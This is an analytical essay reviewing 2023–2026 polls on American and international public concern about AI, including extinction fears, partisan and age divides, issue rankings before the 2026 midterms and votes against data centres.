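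That survey was mainly a check on the large poll YouGov had run a few days before. The earlier poll had asked about concern after mentioning the open letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics thought this might have scared people into worried answers. In the new survey, YouGov moved the question about a pause later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and asked about concern only if a person had not already called extinction by AI impossible. Concern was again 46 percent. Because YouGov made the changes together, some could have raised the figure while others lowered it, but the result makes it unlikely that the letter produced the original answer.

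In the same survey, YouGov tested the wording of its question about a six-month pause by randomly assigning people to one of three versions. Support for a pause was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it included the open letter's warning, and 60 percent when it included both the warning and the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. The wording probably had no large effect, but only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 5 points.

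Numerical estimates also depend on the answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, and saw examples of other rare events for comparison gave far lower estimates than people who answered in percentages. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would have to write 0.0001 percent. Many such people probably write 1 percent instead, which overstates their estimate by a factor of 10,000.

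### What people mean by "concerned"

Even a perfectly balanced question about concern is ambiguous, because people can reasonably take it to be about how likely an outcome is or how bad it would be. If a survey asks how concerned someone is about the possibility that AI will end the human race, the same person could answer "not at all" because they think it will almost certainly never happen, or "very" because the death of everyone would be the worst thing imaginable.

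When people say how concerned they are about a possible cause of human extinction, most seem to take into account how likely it is, not only how bad extinction would be. YouGov asked about nine causes, and concern ranged from 66 percent for nuclear weapons to 25 percent for an alien invasion. Only 10 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. If people were reporting only how bad extinction would be, they should have been about equally concerned about every cause, because the outcome is the same.

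But concern depends on more than how likely people think a threat is. In the same survey, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. Some respondents may welcome the prospect, or see no use in worrying about something nobody can prevent. For AI, the figures were almost equal, with 44 percent calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46 percent concerned.

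People readily say they are "somewhat concerned". A quarter of the public say so about an alien invasion, so a total that combines "somewhat" and "very" concerned will make almost any danger look widely feared. The share who are very concerned is probably a better guide to serious worry about AI. YouGov has found that share to be between 16 and 19 percent whenever it has published the figure since 2023, and Quinnipiac's 38 percent is about twice that.

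### Worry in daily life

People can also tell a survey that they are concerned about AI but rarely worry about it in daily life. In the spring of 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same spring, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives. It estimated that 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all, 21 percent a fair amount, and fewer than 10 percent a lot or more.

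Those figures are now more than three years old, and pollsters don't seem to have repeated the question. The closest recent substitute is YouGov's spring 2026 survey, which let people pick any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned", 23 percent "scared" and 14 percent "overwhelmed". People can be scared of AI without worrying about it every day, and they may be scared of things other than extinction. The share who worry every day is therefore probably smaller than the 23 percent who said they were scared.

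The same survey suggests that this is because people expect AI to change society more than their own lives. While 61 percent thought it would affect society a lot, only 19 percent thought it would affect their own life a lot. 46 percent expected its effects on society to be negative, compared with 28 percent for its effects on themselves. About three quarters were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, but only 36 percent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it. Of all respondents, 2 percent said that this had already happened to them.

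Extinction would affect everybody's life a lot, so some of the 45 percent who were concerned about it must have been thinking of a distant future, or of a chance too small for them to expect it. Extinction also drew the least concern of the 16 dangers YouGov asked about on the same scale. Between 65 and 81 percent were concerned about each of the others, which included deepfakes, loss of privacy, surveillance and crime.

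## Which groups and countries are more concerned

In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

Most surveys that compare groups or countries ask about AI in general, not extinction. The people most uneasy about AI in general are not always the most worried about extinction.

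### The new political divide in the United States

In Pew's surveys, Democrats have overtaken Republicans in the share who are more concerned than excited about AI. In 2023 the share was 59 percent among Republicans and 46 percent among Democrats, going by the changes that Pew Research Center (2025) reports. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In June 2026 it was 49 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*, which came out on September 16. Roser includes the 2026 result in the Our World in Data comparison.

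The 7-point gap is larger than chance would likely produce in a survey of 3,488 people. Pew did its interviews in June, so the resignations and warnings of September can't have caused the gap. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, while the national figure was 52 percent in both years.

Other polls from 2026 find a gap in the same direction, though its size varies a lot. Two are from YouGov: *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from February and March, and *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, from May. A third is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), which covers one survey from the spring and one from the summer, mostly of the same people.

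| Opinion | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (September) | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society (May) | YouGov | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (February–March) | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (June) | Pew, in Roser | 56% | 49% | 7 |
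| AI will have a negative effect on the country (June–July) | Annenberg | 41% | 36% | 5 |

Annenberg's gap is too small to distinguish from chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points. YouGov's 24-point gap is the newest and by far the largest, but YouGov asked a different question and counted only people who gave the strongest answer, so the result doesn't show that the divide grew fivefold over the summer.

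### A study that found no divide

A study from October 2025, described by Travis M. in *Study Report*, found that people's politics were almost unrelated to their concern about AI. Clearer Thinking, which makes free reasoning tools, recruited 403 people through the platform Positly and asked them to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The problems included job losses, scams, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

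People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so the researchers averaged each person's 16 ratings into a single score. They tried to predict that score from twelve traits, including age, education, income, religiosity and three measures of conservatism. None of the political measures had a significant effect, and all twelve traits together explained only 8 percent of the variation in scores. Travis M. concluded that AI had not yet been politicised.

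The 8 percent figure sounds as if it rules out any real divide, but it doesn't. If two groups of equal size answer yes at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two, the correlation between group and answer is

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}}$$

With 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives worried, the correlation between ideology and worry ($r$) is 0.17, so ideology explains about 3 percent of the variation ($r^2$). The 17-point gap is large, but many conservatives are worried and many liberals are not, so someone's politics is still a poor predictor of their answer.

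The study also had only 403 participants, and in a sample that size, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.1. Pew's 7-point gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.07, so the study could easily have missed it. It would probably have detected a gap as large as the one YouGov found in 2026. Positly's participants are not a random sample of Americans, and they may be less divided than the country as a whole.

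The choice of questions could also have hidden part of a political divide. The 16 problems did not include extinction, and the closest one, superintelligence, made up only a sixteenth of the score. Conservatives were somewhat less concerned about inequality ($r=-0.22$) and discrimination ($r=-0.16$), but these two problems had little effect on the average. The researchers treated correlations weaker than 0.15 as negligible for individual problems, so a modest political gap on superintelligence could have gone unreported.

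Timing is still the best explanation. Four months before the study, Pew had asked a much larger random sample a different question and found the parties equally concerned. Clearer Thinking probably described late 2025 correctly, and the partisan divide opened afterwards.

### Why the parties moved apart

One possible reason is that people worry more about a danger when they distrust the government that would have to deal with it. In 2025, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, according to the Pew Research Center. This explanation fits Pew's figures on concern, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Joe Biden and Democrats are more worried under Donald Trump. It fits the extinction question less well, since conservatives were only 3 points ahead of liberals in 2023.

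Who gives the warnings may also affect concern. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested an argument for worrying about catastrophic risks that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. All three men called for slower development in September, so this difference in reaction could help explain the wide gap YouGov found that month. However, people who find an argument convincing in a message test may not stay worried afterwards. The test also found that people supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

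Some of the partisan divide over AI may also come from older disputes. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties differed most about the environment, which they were arguing about long before AI. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm it, a gap of 21 points, compared with 16 points for jobs and 9 each for privacy and children's safety online.

AI is still less partisan than most issues. In the spring survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. By the summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had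 done too little to regulate AI. Both shares had risen slightly since the spring.

### Age

Older Americans used to be much more concerned about AI than younger ones. That difference has nearly disappeared, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
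|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The gap in concern between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to 4 in 2026. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, which helped keep the national figure flat. The share of people under 30 who are more excited than concerned has fallen from a quarter in 2021 to 11 percent now.

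When Annenberg asked what effect people expect AI to have over the next ten years, young people were clearly the most pessimistic. The table shows the share of each group who, in the summer of 2026, expected a negative effect. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

| Effect on | 18–29 | 65 and over | Non-users | Heavy users |
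|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 47% | 30% | 54% | 29% |
| Jobs | 69% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| The environment | 67% | 35% | 54% | 46% |
| Education | 51% | 29% | 49% | 31% |
| Privacy | 72% | 64% | 68% | 69% |

People over 65 are the most concerned group in Pew's survey and the least pessimistic in Annenberg's. Both results can be right, because a 75-year-old may find AI unsettling and not want to use it, but still expect the country to cope.

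The age gap also depends on the subject. It is 32 points for the environment but 8 for privacy, which could be chance in groups of this size. People under 30 are the most pessimistic age group about jobs in the country, but not about their own. In the spring, 44 percent of people aged 30 to 49 worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, compared with 29 percent of those under 30. YouGov got a much higher figure for under-30s in May, 60 percent, when it asked about AI replacing jobs they rely on, perhaps because some were thinking of jobs they hoped to have.

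### AI use and knowledge

Annenberg found that expectations about AI's effect on the country as a whole differed more by AI use than by age. Non-users were 25 percentage points more likely than heavy users to expect a negative effect. The true gap could well be smaller, since it was 12 points in the spring, when more non-users said they weren't sure.

A survey like this can't show whether using AI makes people less worried about it, because people who dislike AI also avoid it. Heavy users are no less worried than non-users about jobs or privacy. They are more positive about education, and in the spring 72 percent of them expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users. Much of the overall difference may come from heavy users seeing more benefits rather than fewer dangers.

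Concern about extinction showed the opposite pattern. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Few people used AI tools regularly then, and those who did had probably read more about AI and its dangers. The difference may have shrunk or reversed now that AI use is common, but finding out would require a newer poll that repeats the extinction question.

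AI use could also contribute a little to the political divide. In March 2026, 71 percent of very liberal people had tried AI, compared with 61 percent of very conservative people, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). But only 18 percent of very liberal people used it regularly, compared with 28 percent of very conservative people.

Among the general public, knowledge of AI seems to make little difference to concern. In the Clearer Thinking study, how much people said they knew about AI was unrelated to how concerned they were ($\rho=-0.06$), though only 10 of the 403 called themselves experts. In YouGov's survey about technology ending the human race, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41 percent of all adults. Having worked in technology is a loose measure of knowledge, since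 the group presumably includes people in non-technical jobs such as sales.

### Sex, education and income

Women are somewhat more concerned than men. In the Clearer Thinking study, the only traits that predicted concern were being a woman and being spiritual, and both effects were small. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports the same gender difference in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries.

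Survey results on education are mixed. In the 25 countries Pew surveyed, less educated people were more concerned about AI. In the Clearer Thinking study, education made no difference. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, college graduates were the most worried about losing work to AI, according to da Costa in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. But YouGov found more worry about jobs among people with family incomes under $50,000 (56 percent) than among people with higher incomes (47 percent). Graduates usually earn more, so the two American polls are hard to reconcile. Any overall effect of education on concern is probably small.

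### Differences between countries

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, with nearly opposite headlines. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) emphasised pessimism. Five days later, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern.

In the median country in Pew's survey, 37 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 41 percent were equally concerned and excited, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. By contrast, Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, more people had positive than negative feelings about AI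 in 34 countries.

The wording probably explains much of this. "Excited" is a strong word, and someone can find AI useful and mildly promising without being excited about it. Some optimists probably also choose Pew's middle answer, as they seem to in the United States. Some of Gallup's results cover only people who had heard of AI, which leaves out part of the population in poorer countries.

Survey results are much more consistent on where people worry most. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup found high levels of worry in the West. The Social Science Research Council reports that the 32-country Ipsos AI Monitor found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The most concerned countries in Pew's survey were Australia (53 percent), the United States and Brazil (both 52), and Canada (50), according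 to the Russian news report *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026). eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact* reports that only 19 percent of people in India and 16 percent in South Korea were mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey.

Most of the evidence on China comes from Ipsos surveys. According to ISCA, the Singaporean accountants' institute, Ipsos respondents in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more positive than Americans and Europeans about AI's effect on jobs. Ipsos does most of its interviews online, and its samples in China and Indonesia include too many educated city-dwellers to represent the whole population. Some of the enthusiasm may therefore come from oversampling the people who have the most to gain from AI.

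People in optimistic countries can also expect harm from AI. South Koreans were among the least concerned people in Pew's 2025 survey, but in 2026, 76 percent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share of any country. In Singapore, where people are fairly hopeful about AI and jobs, 58 percent told Ipsos that AI made them anxious.

### Why countries differ

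Wealth is the most common explanation for the differences between countries. Richer countries have more office workers, whose jobs AI seems most likely to affect. But Brazil, a middle-income country, is about as concerned as the United States, so wealth can't explain all of the difference. Part of the gap in concern about jobs also exists because more people in poorer countries have no opinion. In many middle-income countries, people with more money and education were more likely to expect job losses, and TechSpot reports that much of this was because people with less of both were less sure what would happen. If more people in these countries form an opinion about AI, the gap with rich countries could shrink even if nobody changes their mind.

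Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to explain much by itself about how concerned a country is. More than half of people in both Australia and Singapore told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI, yet Australia is among the most concerned countries and Singapore is fairly optimistic.

Trust in government fits the pattern better. Only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in a survey cited by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026). The average was 54 percent, and the share was 76 percent in Indonesia and 81 percent in Singapore. Pew Research Center also found that, within countries, people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. But the causation could go either way, because someone who expects little harm from AI doesn't need to trust the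 government much to think it can handle the problem. People in some countries may also give more favourable survey answers on any subject.

The effect of culture is harder to test. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared nine rich countries and found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Wealth can't easily explain this difference. English speakers may read more of the same alarming news from Silicon Valley, but the survey didn't test this. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), which discusses a survey of 40,000 consumers, also names cultural attitudes as a cause, but doesn't separate them from trust or perceived risk.

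These comparisons assume that people in different countries understand the questions the same way. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is clear in one country can confuse people in another, and that many people have heard of AI without using it. Gallup is measuring AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in 2026, which should at least show how much the choice of countries has affected earlier results.

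There is hardly any international evidence on concern about extinction, since pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about it in many countries. The closest substitute is a Public First poll in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that loss of human control was among the most common fears in that poll and that many people described AI taking over. But people who fear a takeover may be picturing anything from a chatbot that disobeys instructions to the end of the world. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, slightly more Dutch than American participants named AI unprompted, but the difference could easily be chance. Americans are more uneasy about AI than people in most other countries, but it is unclear whether they are also more afraid that it will kill everyone.

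## Priority: why worried people rank AI below other issues

Few of the Americans who worry about AI treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27 percent expected extinction and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two.

The magazine's headline was that these voters "don't care". That goes too far, because leaving AI off a list of two only means that two other issues matter more. But the figures are stranger than the headline suggests. If people's answers about extinction had nothing to do with their priorities, the share who expected extinction and left AI out would be

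$$0.27\times(1-0.06)\approx 0.25$$

which is what the poll found. About 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else, and a gap that small could be chance. About two thirds of the voters who did rank AI highly didn't expect extinction at all. Presumably they were thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills.

### How AI ranked before the election

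Before the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, pollsters asked about priorities in several ways, and AI's share ranged from 35 percent to about 1 percent. The highest figure came from an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85 percent said the economy was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care, 64 percent for the war with Iran and 35 percent for AI.

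Those five shares add up to 337 percent, so people called more than three of the five issues most important on average. They could name AI without leaving out the economy. Still, a third of adults did name AI, which shows they aren't indifferent to it.

AI does far worse when people can pick only one or two issues. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. One percent chose AI, while 15 percent chose government corruption.

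Open-ended questions give similar results. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports what 2,779 registered voters most wanted their local candidates to talk about. The economy came first with 29 percent, and AI did not reach the 4 percent needed to appear in the published results. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", drew 1 percent in September, compared with 31 percent for economic problems. Gallup's July survey sampled 1,200 adults (Gallup, 2026), and 1 percent of a sample that size is about a dozen people.

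| What people said | Pollster | Date (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among the most important issues for my vote | AP-NORC | October | 35% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument | May–June | 6% |
| AI is the issue I most want candidates to discuss | Daniller and colleagues | July | under 4% |
| AI should be Congress's top priority | Navigator Research | May | 1% |
| Technology is the country's most important problem | Gallup | September | 1% |

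On election day, about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI, health care, immigration and the war. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest in Gallup's October survey.

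These rankings probably understate how much AI matters to voters, because someone who fears losing her job to AI may answer "the economy". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think this is common. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable. Answers about other issues could therefore include a good deal of worry about AI taking jobs, but it's harder to see which of them would include a fear of extinction from AI.

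### The votes against data centres

In November, voters did side against data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, in nearly every local ballot measure on them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

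The result fits national opinion. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 21 percent supported one. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it takes up a physical location.

The complaints about data centres are mostly local. Residents in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* object to noise, falling property values, and energy and water use. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* adds that many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills, and that candidates have made both part of one story about affordability. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, reports that the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement in Pennsylvania comparing data centres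 with earlier companies that took what they wanted and left a mess. Some opponents also fear that AI will take jobs or escape human control, but a person can vote against a data centre without sharing those fears.

The ballot measures don't establish that people give AI priority once it comes close to home, because they also differed from the priority polls in other ways. Voters don't have to weigh a ballot measure against inflation, since they can reject a data centre and then choose a member of Congress on the basis of grocery prices. A measure also offers a clear choice with a visible result. And measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong.

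Gallup's October survey is a better test, because it asked how important data centre construction was to people's vote for Congress. Thirty percent called it extremely important, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. That is a high share for an issue that hardly existed a few years ago. But people rated each issue separately, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would put data centres first.

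### Six explanations

Researchers and pollsters have offered several reasons why people who worry about AI still rank it below other issues. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The danger seems distant | AI harms that touch daily life get more priority than extinction |
| Other problems are more urgent | Other long-term dangers also rank low, and AI rises when urgent problems ease |
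| People avoid thoughts of death | People who hear a warning about extinction dismiss it |
| People underestimate how fast AI improves | Priority rises when people learn how fast it is improving |
| People lack information | Priority rises when people hear the arguments, and is already high among those who know them |
| The survey answer was never a firm belief | Answers change easily and have little to do with other choices |

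### Distance

Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for The Argument, think the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. For most industries, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. Most voters work in neither, so they may have been responding to what they had heard rather than to their own experience.

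Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationwide, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. If AI is similar, voters could give it low priority for years and then much higher priority after a crisis.

The most direct evidence on distance comes from a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on October 20–21, 2025. They recruited 1,063 Americans from online panels and tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages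 they might all have rated highly on a scale.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did very well, while those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably doesn't explain the order.

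Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that it performed worst "across all demographics". The paper also tested only three messages per theme, so a single message could change a theme's score considerably. Without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, mental health would have averaged about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. A better-written message about extinction might also have raised the score for existential risk.

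The method also measures only relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. It didn't measure whether people took any action, such as signing a petition or calling a politician. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy, and the paper argues for campaigning on jobs and children instead of extinction. This is a reason to want an independent repeat, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

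The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Whichever they read, participants worried more about present harms than about a future catastrophe.

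Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes, as some critics fear. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but concern about bias and job losses stayed high. The university's account gives no figures for the size of these effects, and even large experiments can miss small effects. If each experiment had about 3,300 participants in four equal groups, a difference of up to about 5 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance.

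The experiments make it unlikely that greater fear of extinction leaves people less worried about other issues. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not how people rank issues, and one issue can only move up a ranking if another moves down. A campaign about extinction might therefore still push present harms down people's lists without making anyone less worried about them.

Search data offer weaker support for the distance explanation. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they surged as the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Parents can easily imagine such a death in their own family. But a search shows only curiosity, and the surge came during a burst of news that may have had other effects.

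People don't necessarily rank a problem highly just because it could affect them personally. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year. Yet only 1 percent of adults told Gallup in September that unemployment or jobs was the country's most important problem, down from 3 percent in March. The focus groups behind the message test suggest why. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so they rarely saw the threat as a political issue.

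### More urgent problems

Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84 percent of registered voters in October called the economy very important to their vote. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) adds that inflation has been the country's leading issue for four years. A person who can't pay this month's bills has an obvious reason to put them ahead of a danger that might never happen. Ruth, the school secretary, would have had to drop either grocery prices or her mother's care home to make room for AI.

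Other possible causes of extinction also rank low, as we would expect if urgent problems crowd out distant ones. Americans chose climate change and nuclear war far more often than AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction. Yet in September 2026, only 1 percent told Gallup that the environment, pollution or climate change was the most important problem, and 2 percent named war in general or the fear of it. More people, 7 percent, named the war in the Middle East, which was already happening.

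Americans rarely call climate change or nuclear weapons the country's most important problem, even though schools have taught children about both for decades and both are the subject of well-known campaigns. This is probably the best evidence that AI's low rank has little to do with AI itself.

It's less clear that AI would rank higher if prices stopped rising. Between May and July 2026, the share of people who named an economic problem to Gallup fell from 37 to 28 percent, but the technology category stayed below half a percent throughout. Immigration rose from 8 to 12 percent, and complaints about the government rose from 26 to 28. Those small increases could be chance, but many issues besides the economy clearly rank ahead of AI.

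### Fear of death and misjudged growth

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid warnings about extinction because they don't want to think about their own death. They rely on terror management theory, according to which people who are reminded of death become anxious and respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may therefore dismiss the warning instead of acting on it. They even say that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

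The experiments mostly count against this. Headlines about catastrophe made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more afraid of it rather than dismissive of it. A single article or video led many participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study to move AI up their lists. In the message test, weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, although both themes are about mass death. Messages about children did very well, even though people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide.

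The researchers themselves discuss one counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy even though it confronted viewers with death on a huge scale. They reply that viewers knew the pictures from Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But if familiarity made the difference, then people don't engage with AI extinction because it is unfamiliar, and the fear of death explains little.

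People may also avoid warnings in ways that experiments can't detect. Participants read what researchers give them, but at home they can scroll past an article or change the channel. This avoidance would keep awareness low, but it wouldn't explain why people in The Argument's poll who had thought about extinction enough to call it likely still ranked AI below other issues.

Another suggested explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of these tasks doubles every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, the system could complete tasks that take a person $2^9=512$ hours. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects another hour to be added every four months would predict only 10 hours. In experiments on growth in general, even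 highly educated people who know about the bias make this kind of mistake.

People who underestimate how fast AI is improving might think a danger five years away is fifty years away, and so see it as less urgent. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many have noticed the speed even if they underestimate where it leads. None of the experiments tested this explanation. Testing it would require telling some people how fast AI is improving and comparing their priorities with those of people who weren't told.

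### Missing information

Perhaps people would give AI more priority if they knew the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

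About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase was largest among people who knew little about the subject.

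| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The arguments seem to have made newcomers more worried, at least for an hour. But if people mainly lacked information, those who already knew the arguments should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they didn't. After the event, the newcomers were more worried than the experts, possibly because the newcomers had heard mostly one side. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, but ten is too few to say much about experts in general.

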